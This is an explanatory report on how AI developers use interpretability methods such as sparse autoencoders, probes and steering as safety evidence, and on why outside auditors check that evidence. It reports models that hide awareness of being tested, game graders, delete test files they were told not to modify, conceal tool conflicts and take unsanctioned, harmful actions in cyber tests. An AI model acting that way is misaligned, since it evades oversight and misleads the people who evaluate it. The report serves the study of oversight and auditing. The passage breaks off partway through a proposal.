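# Outside researchers as independent checks on developers' interpretability evidence

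## What interpretability evidence is and who checks it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that build large language models now use its methods partly to support claims about safety, for instance that a model did not secretly recognise that it was being tested. Interpretability evidence here means a claim about what a model represents or computes that is based at least partly on the model's internal numbers. The companies devised many of the methods, and normally only they can run them on their closed models. Outside researchers have tested some of the methods on models that anyone can download. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether outside checks are necessary and how much they can establish.

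### Activations, features and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list has a fixed length, called the layer's dimension, which is in the thousands for large models. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one axis for each number in the list.

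It would be convenient if each entry stood for one concept. Mostly it doesn't. Single entries, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and the term for such neurons is polysemantic. Much interpretability work therefore assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space, some particular mixture of entries, and calls that direction a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the properties "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. If the assumption holds, an activation z is a sum of feature directions w, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature in the text at hand:

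z = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a model represents more features than its space has dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap, which is called superposition. A readout along one direction then also picks up any overlapping features that are present. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most texts.

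What a tool finds in an activation depends on the tool as well as on the model, as a small example from Shi and colleagues illustrates. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, z = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, −1 means that only the second is, and 0 means that neither or both are. The ambiguity of 0 is the only source of error for a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, both appear together in one text in 10,000, and this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance in each feature. A decoder restricted to a linear formula (multiplying z by one constant and adding another) recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

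Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy case somebody chose the directions. In a trained model nobody knows in advance what the features are or how many there are, and researchers have to estimate them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network built for that job. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out its basic form. An encoder turns the activation z into a longer list s, and a decoder turns s back into an approximation ẑ of the original:

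s = ReLU(zE + b)

ẑ = sD + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of s is a latent. Each row of D is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. The list s has many more entries than z, because the aim is to separate more concepts than the layer has axes. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this quantity small:

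loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖s‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to α times the sum of the latents' values. The researchers choose α. A higher α leaves fewer latents active, which makes each one easier to interpret, but it loses more information about the activation.

An example with two dimensions and three latents shows the penalty's effect. The decoder directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Latent values of 2, 0 and 0 reconstruct the activation (2, 0) exactly. Values of 3, 1 and 1 do too, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is 2α for the first set of values and 5α for the second, so the first has the lower loss, and the autoencoder shows one strongly present concept. It would show only that concept even if the text contained all three, at strengths of 3, 1 and 1.

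The loss does not measure whether the model uses the directions in D. A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary, and it may or may not match a feature of the model.

Latents also come without labels. Researchers commonly label a latent by summarising what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common, or by looking at which output words lie closest to its direction. Shu and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of the true features to score the results against. Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as how accurate the reconstruction is or how well a latent's description predicts when it is active.

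Several newer methods start from a similar idea. Transcoders approximate what a layer computes, attribution graphs trace which features influenced which others on one prompt, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into sentences and then back into an activation.

### Probes, steering and ablation

To build a probe, researchers first choose a concept, such as honesty. They then collect the model's activations on honest and dishonest statements and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry information about honesty, but the model may not use it. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. A linear probe would do badly on the one-number example above, even though both features are present. This is a problem for safety claims, because many of them assert that something is absent, such as a hidden goal or awareness of being tested.

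In steering and ablation, researchers change a model's activations while it runs and observe how its output changes. Steering adds or subtracts a direction, while ablation removes a feature, for example by setting it to zero. If a model behaves differently after researchers remove a supposed "this is a test" feature, the feature probably affected its behavior. The label could still be wrong, since the same direction may also represent something else.

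Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, according to what the claim commits its author to:

1. The activation carries some information about the feature.
2. A stated type of decoder can read the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. The method has found the feature's actual direction.
4. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour intact.
5. Ablating or steering the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
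6. The explanation correctly predicts what happens in cases to which nobody fitted it.

A claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claim at the level below. An SAE's reconstruction can stand in for the activation (level 4) even when the explanation built on it does not match the model's own computation (level 6). The levels are most useful for spotting claims that go beyond their evidence. "The activations contain information about deception" is a level 1 claim. "The model refused because it noticed the deception" needs evidence at level 5 at least, and probably level 6, which a successful probe does not provide.

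### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Readers outside a company usually find interpretability evidence in a few types of document. One is the system card, which some developers call a model card, published with a new model to describe it and its tests. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish a transparency report at each release. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system or model card can satisfy this requirement, and developers with revenues above $500 million must also disclose whether third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared 100 such cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

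A risk report is broader. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time and some that only staff use. It must describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and tendencies, and the precautions in place, and then explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. An earlier report, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, covered only the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first full report under the new policy is more than 100 pages long, and its table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted.

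A safety case is an argument, whereas a system card is mostly a record. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other industries in which failure can kill people adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, the evidence for it and a scope. The objective must be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Under this definition, a developer cannot meet the objective by showing that it applied the best available interpretability methods, because that describes a process. The argument must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds.

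Feakins and colleagues, who come from engineering, think AI safety cases have drifted from the engineering practice they were based on. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash, and that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. Done badly, a safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its guidelines, as described in Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, also require a member of another team to look for holes in the case and write a dissenting report. This is a real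 check, although the person who carries it out works for OpenAI.

### Method checks and claim checks

Checking interpretability evidence can mean testing a technique or testing a finding, and the two jobs need different things.

A method check tests whether a technique works in general. For example, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose result Shi and colleagues cite, constrained sparse autoencoders so that the learned directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features, whichever company trained it. A researcher can run a test like this on an open model without asking a developer for anything.

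A claim check tests whether a particular finding about a particular model is true. Suppose a system card reports that researchers suppressed a "this is a test" feature in a new model and that the model behaved just as well without it. To check this, an outsider would need the model, the direction the developer suppressed and the prompts it used. The outsider would repeat the experiment, then perhaps suppress a random direction for comparison or look for other directions that carry the same information. If the model is closed, an outsider can do none of this without the developer's cooperation.

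Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose routine checks of developers' safety and security claims. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of those claims by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also assess a company's practices against relevant standards. They argue for this because readers of public documents can rarely tell the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

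A failed method check lowers confidence in every finding that relies on the method, including findings about models that no outsider has examined. A particular finding may still be true, and other evidence may support it. A passed check is much weaker evidence about these findings, because a company can apply a sound technique to badly chosen prompts, and a technique that works on a small open model may not work on a far larger closed one.

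Some reviews of confidential material fall short of a claim check. Under Anthropic's review procedure, outside reviewers receive its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish comments on the reasoning, ideally within 30 days. The company expects to spend some time answering their questions. But Anthropic does not mention access to weights or activations in the procedure, so a reviewer who doubted an interpretability result could challenge the argument based on it but could not rerun the experiment.

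### Who counts as outside

"Outside" here means outside the developer whose evidence is in question. University groups do much of the work on methods. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce evaluate models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also evaluate models, and they draft templates for safety cases. Other outside researchers work at commercial interpretability firms such as Goodfire, or publish independently without pay or institutional backing. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a mix of authors, including people from Cambridge, Stanford, METR, an insurance company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions, as well as four who give their affiliation as "Independent".

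Independence requires more than not being employed by the developer. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and their superiors may not hold a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy warns against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. That condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the field has so few developers to work with.

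People also move between the companies and the bodies that assess them. A reviewer who hopes to work at a laboratory has a reason to be lenient, and one who recently left it may be judging former colleagues' work, or their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Anthropic picks its own reviewers, although since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, has had the power to approve the choice, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

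Outside researchers who write a paper with a company's staff know the work well and often get access they could not get otherwise. But they also share the credit if the result holds up, which makes them less convincing as judges of it.

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Anthropic promises reviewers of its risk reports more freedom to publish. They may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture and size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct. The policy requires such a review if the trust requests one, or if a report both covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that an outside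 reader can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed that threshold.

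## How developers use interpretability evidence in safety decisions

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of the safety argument it expected to need for more capable models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not negligible. They focused mainly on Claude Opus 4, and were moderately confident that it had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They based this on the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. One reader of the full report pointed out that they used no interpretability.

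Behavioural evidence was probably good enough for Opus 4, which was unreliable at long, complicated tasks. This evidence gets weaker as models get better at noticing tests, since a model that notices a test may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Much of the interpretability work in Anthropic's later system cards deals with this problem.

### Evaluation awareness that the model does not mention

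Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is verbalized if the model mentions it in its answer or its written reasoning (the chain of thought), and unverbalized if only the activations indicate it. For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured both kinds in automated audits, in which other AI models try to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers first removed transcripts that explicitly mentioned testing. They then used an activation verbalizer, the half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that turns activations into text, just before each of the model's replies. They searched the resulting text for descriptions of the conversation as an evaluation.

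They found no awareness of either kind in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and some form of awareness, mostly unverbalized, in the remaining 7.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the split as 6.5% unverbalized and 0.8% verbalized. Those figures add up to 7.3%, and the missing 0.3 points may be turns with both kinds, which Anthropic's chart shows as a separate category. Someone who read only the model's own words would have missed most of the awareness that the verbalizer picked up.

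The rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Unverbalized awareness appeared in 28.7% of separate conversations and in most full investigations, which contain many conversations. Anthropic thinks "debrief" conversations that discuss evaluation openly may inflate the investigation figure.

As a control, the researchers ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of staff using the coding tool Claude Code. It detected awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, so it does respond to something that distinguishes audits from ordinary work. That could partly be drama, because audits involve shutdown threats and uranium purchases, and Anthropic concedes that false positives might be more common in high-stakes real use. The exact percentage deserves little trust, because the verbalizer agreed only weakly with a separate probe for the same thing, built from prompts with and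 without a statement that the situation was a test.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, where NLAs had already revealed unspoken awareness of being tested during the pre-release audit. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the NLA explanation for any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never verbalized any awareness. Two of 50 Claude Code transcripts also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

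The Anthropic team treats these rates as useful for comparing evaluations, not as estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test. One of the team's own results shows that the rates can be too low. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly stated. The 50 tokens apparently didn't include the short passage where the model said it was being tested, and even the tokens next to that passage showed no sign of this awareness.

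### Suppressing the awareness

Detecting awareness does not show whether it changes behaviour. To test this, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and later in an early version of Mythos Preview.

For Mythos Preview, the researchers built three steering vectors from contrasting pairs of prompts. The pairs contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. They subtracted each vector from the activations at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average activation size in the middle layer. Steering much more strongly made the model's output odd. For comparison, they also used vectors with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

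Suppression reduced verbalized awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse increased most, with smaller increases in obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

This is probably where interpretability matters most in the card. The rest of the audit records what the model does when it may suspect a test, and steering gives at least a rough idea of what it would do if it did not. But the experiment is informative only where the model shows some awareness of being tested that steering can suppress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined the Opus 4.6 steering runs and found almost no such awareness in six of the nine evaluations, even before steering. Unchanged behaviour in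 those six would therefore give little reassurance about how the model acts when it does not suspect a test.

Researchers can also study how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior by changing its written reasoning, which requires permission to edit that text but not the activations. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

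OpenAI has also compared tests with real use directly. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse on safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or incorrect objective for the evaluation shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions. If Claude models are similar, a single "this is a test" vector may not be specific enough, because it leaves out what the model thinks the test is about.

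It is unclear how much evaluation awareness changes the behaviour of Anthropic's newest models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had given 43% of the model's audit transcripts an awareness score of 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A 6 means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. These figures can't be compared with the 7.6% of turns in Mythos Preview, which is a different measure. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

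A small outside test suggests the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The test needed no access to the model's internals, but it covered a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

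### Leads for auditors and investigators

Interpretability has been more convincing as a source of leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's text referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the diagnosis no longer depended on the NLA.

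Another case concerned possible dishonesty. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The text mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had precomputed the answer. The evidence for the researchers' reading of its intent is weaker, since it depends on where certain words appeared in the output of a tool that is known to invent details.

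By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was also using SAE features to search transcripts from training. Its system flagged transcripts in which features for deception, reward hacking and similar concepts were unusually active, grouped them with Claude's help and passed the most worrying groups to human reviewers. In one transcript, the model used macros in a script despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about grading. The search influenced decisions, since Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found. False leads do little harm in this use because they only take up some of the reviewers' time, but the search provides no evidence that unflagged transcripts were fine.

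Interpretability played a smaller part when Anthropic investigated models that had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. In July 2026 Anthropic said that the model appeared to have believed this, but in September it withdrew that judgement and described the reasoning as biased. The strongest evidence was behavioural. Researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it mostly carried on. They also showed the individual tool outputs to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. The interpretability evidence only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements didn't match its internal state, and the conclusion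 would stand without it.

The overall risk ratings also seem to depend mainly on evidence other than interpretability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report for Mythos Preview, starts with evidence from how people use the model, experience with earlier models and the monitoring of training. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability showed the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. Yet according to the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, Mythos 5's general-release counterpart, as very low. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after the break-ins became public, and gave those disclosures as the reason in the September card for Mythos 5.1. By then, the UK AI Security Institute had also reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned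 actions in nine of 43 test runs, a case that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later examined.

### From a readout to a safety claim

An interpretability result supports a safety claim only through a chain of premises, which developers rarely write out. Take the steering experiment on Mythos Preview. Suppressing evaluation awareness produced no serious deception, and one could conclude that the model was not hiding deceptive tendencies behind good test behaviour. Anthropic does not put it this baldly, but the result is reassuring only to the extent that something like this follows. The argument needs four premises:

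1. The steering vectors represent the model's recognition of tests.
2. The researchers applied them correctly, with enough strength and in suitable scenarios.
3. The result also holds for the version of the model that people use.
4. If the model had been hiding deceptive tendencies, the experiment would have revealed them.

Subtracting the vectors made the model mention tests less, which gives some support to the claim that they represent test recognition. But a vector can represent more than its label suggests. Mythos Preview had a feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code". When researchers amplified this feature while the model was searching for login credentials, the model searched less and often refused outright. The feature seemed to represent disapproval of risky code as well as the topic itself. A test-awareness vector could likewise include some general caution. Suppressing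 it would then make the model more cooperative with misuse, the largest effect Anthropic found, whether or not the model had recognised a test. Control vectors about trains can't rule this out, so vectors for ordinary caution, unconnected with testing, would be a better comparison.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the choices involved in applying a method correctly. The steering was close to the maximum strength the model could tolerate, but it may still not have been enough to remove the awareness. The choice of layer can also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in its reward model, the system that scores responses during training. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced text about reward-model errors. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the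 model did not, though they did mention some of the specific habits that resulted. Someone reading a risk report couldn't notice such a choice. Even METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August 2026 report, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the text.

Anthropic ran the steering experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview and acknowledges that the numbers may not match those for the final, deployed version. This could matter a good deal, because Anthropic found that an individual feature's effect on behaviour often changed between stages of post-training (the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant). A vector that suppresses test awareness at one stage might do something else at the next.

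The last premise, that a null result means absence, is the weakest, and developers themselves don't always accept it. In another Mythos Preview transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer produced text about grading at roughly 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that its SAEs were too small to have learned the feature. That is a reasonable guess, and it implies that a null result from the SAEs alone would have been very weak evidence of absence. Similarly, the SAE in the Haiku experiment had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model errors that connected them.

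### How much a null result is worth

The value of a null result depends on the method's detection rate, which is the probability that it would find a hidden goal if there were one. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. (The number is purely for illustration.) Picture 1,000 such models, of which 100 have a hidden goal, and an audit that never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 90% of hidden goals, it misses 10. It therefore passes 910 models, and 10 of those, or 1.1%, have a hidden goal. With a starting probability p and a detection rate d, the probability after a null result is:

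p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

At a detection rate of 50%, the audit misses 50 hidden goals and passes 950 models, so the probability falls only to 5.3%. At a detection rate of zero, it stays at 10%. False alarms change these results little. If the audit wrongly flagged 5% of the models without a hidden goal, the first two results would be 1.2% and 5.5%.

If the detection rate is completely unknown, the probability of a hidden goal after one null result could be anywhere from almost zero to 10%. To get a single figure, the reader has to assign probabilities to the possible detection rates. If the method is equally likely to detect 90% of hidden goals or none, it misses 55 of the 100 on average, and the probability after one null result is 5.8%.

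| Detection rate | Probability after one null result | After two null results |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Unknown (equally likely to be 90% or zero) | 5.8% | 5.3% |

After one audit, an unknown rate gives much the same result as a middling one, but the results differ when the developer repeats the audit. With a known rate of 50%, a second null result halves the probability of a hidden goal again, provided that the second audit's misses are independent of the first's. With the unknown rate, the probability hardly changes. Of the 55 hidden goals that the first audit misses on average, 50 are missed because the method doesn't work, and running it again won't catch them. Ten clean audits with one unvalidated method would leave the probability at about 5.3%. Testing the method itself, or auditing with an unrelated method, would be more useful than repeating the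 same audit.

Doubts about the other premises also lower the detection rate. If a method catches 90% of hidden goals in laboratory tests but has only a 70% chance of working at all on the deployed model, its effective detection rate is 63%. A null result then lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 3.9% instead of 1.1%.

Nobody outside the companies can give the real detection rate for hidden goals in frontier models, and the companies may not know it either. The Haiku experiment involved one planted goal in one small, older model, and a goal that arises by accident could be harder to find than a planted one. In at least one known case, Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what Mythos 5 later showed, though that was a miss by its whole process and not by interpretability alone.

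## The view that outside checks are necessary

Outsiders do not know how often the companies' interpretability methods would miss a hidden goal, so a reader who accepts a reassuring result is largely taking the developer's word for it. Many researchers think claims about frontier models need better support than that. Their argument is roughly that developers want a reassuring result and have many choices in how they analyze a model, and that there are usually several plausible explanations of a large model's behavior. Because readers cannot rerun the analysis to see what other choices would have shown, these researchers think someone without a stake in the answer has to do it for them.

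### The developer's interest in the answer

A company that is racing to release better models also decides when its own models are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and say it can put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. The conflict can matter even when everyone is honest, since members of close-knit teams often keep their doubts to themselves. Before several releases, outside testers at British and American government institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

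The conflict can also affect what a company looks for. *We Need 3rd Party Training Run Assessments* (2026), a post from the evaluation group Apollo Research, considers a model that schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If the finished model shows no sign of scheming, the developer has no product reason to look for it. The post also reports an impression, from conversations with developers' staff, that they tend to trace every failure to a local cause, such as a bad dataset. Developers may have an incentive to prefer this diagnosis, because a local cause is easier to fix than a general tendency of the training.

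Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, applied the argument to interpretability in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*. Before Anthropic published a large study of sparse autoencoders, Casper listed ten things it might achieve, and he later judged that it had achieved three. The study showed that the method could find safety-relevant features, but not that it could compete with other ways of finding and removing a harmful behaviour. Casper praised the experiments but criticised the cherry-picked examples and lack of peer review, and he began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety did. One commenter replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained unsolved, and Casper largely accepted this. The dispute shows that readers can conclude little from examples the developer picked, though it does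 not establish that Anthropic misled anyone.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

A conflict of interest would do little harm if the method allowed only one answer. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how far this is true of circuit discovery, a family of methods that search for the part of a model responsible for a behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small, which is old and tiny by current standards, and looked at how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

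Mahale varied seven settings that an analyst has to choose, including how to disable a connection and how to score the result, and took every option from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends on a few components in the late layers. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. If statement c came up n_c times among N results, the probability that two randomly chosen results disagree is:

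F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

F, the share of pairs that disagreed, was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41% of the results, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the second most common, with 28%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. Holding the scoring method constant, the most influential setting, only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Mahale also tried a much vaguer statement, naming only early, middle or late layers, and compared only circuits of equal size. Even then, 27.1% of pairs disagreed.

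The circuits weren't arbitrary, since random circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often. Mahale counts every published option as equally defensible, though experts might agree to rule some out. The study covers only one model and one task, and it doesn't test the methods that Anthropic's system cards mostly rely on. But those methods involve similar choices, such as which layer to read and how strongly to steer, and nobody has published a comparable grid for them on a frontier model.

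Choices like these add noise to the results, which becomes bias if the analyst cares about the outcome. Suppose a model has a hidden goal, and each reasonable way of looking for it has a 20% chance of finding nothing. A developer that runs one analysis gets false reassurance 20% of the time. A second developer suspects a fault in the analysis whenever it finds something, and tries again, up to ten analyses in total. If the analyses err independently, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The true figure would be lower, because real analyses of one model would tend to fail together. The published result would look the same in both cases, and the second developer might sincerely believe that it had only been fixing faulty analyses.

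### Plausible stories

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

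The paper reproduces the effect in a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Although this model had learned nothing, some patterns in its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple probe also predicted whether the review was favourable better than one would expect from an untrained network. A standard statistical correction removes the spurious correlations. For the harder cases, the paper recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the model and reporting only results that go beyond those from the copy.

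Trained models pose another problem that this comparison does not solve. A large network often has several pathways that could each produce a behaviour alone. Researchers can then find incompatible explanations that all pass their tests, or disable a pathway that matters and see no change because another one takes over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that a correct explanation can leave out mechanisms that contribute to the same behaviour. Most circuit methods explain how a model chose a single token, while a safety claim usually concerns behaviour over thousands of tokens.

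That plausible explanations are easy to find is a reason for better statistics, but a careful company could run the randomised comparison itself and publish the result. The case for outsiders also depends on the developer having an interest in stopping at a convenient explanation, and on readers having no way to look for a rival one.

### Why outputs are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors access to a model's internals. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. An auditor can prove that a failure exists this way, but no finite number of queries can rule out failures. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and a developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

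Auditors can do much more with white-box access, which includes the weights and activations. They can calculate which small changes to an input will do the most damage, instead of guessing, and they can retrain the model briefly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. They can also use interpretability. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. Using outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which this did not happen. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether a classifier can use the activations to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it cannot, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to their politics.

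This example makes a weaker case for access than the other techniques do. A classifier can miss information that is present in a form it cannot detect. And if a user has just stated their politics, a capable model will almost certainly encode that information whether or not it panders, so the test would rarely come out negative. Casper and colleagues themselves describe the interpretability methods as imperfect, and white-box access as necessary for rigour but not sufficient.

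Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They don't expect companies to volunteer all this, since disclosure could expose weak performance or create legal liability. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a poor audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators to relax.

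*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It cites one advantage of black-box results, that they are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That was a reasonable claim in 2024, but it no longer holds for models that recognise tests and change their behaviour. Outputs also can't confirm a developer's claim about what happened in the model's activations.

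### Equal access for outside evaluators

In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI, a non-profit think tank that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, turned the problem of test recognition into a proposal about access. They argue that evaluators must now assume that a model may know it is being tested, even if it never mentions this. Their proposal has three parts:

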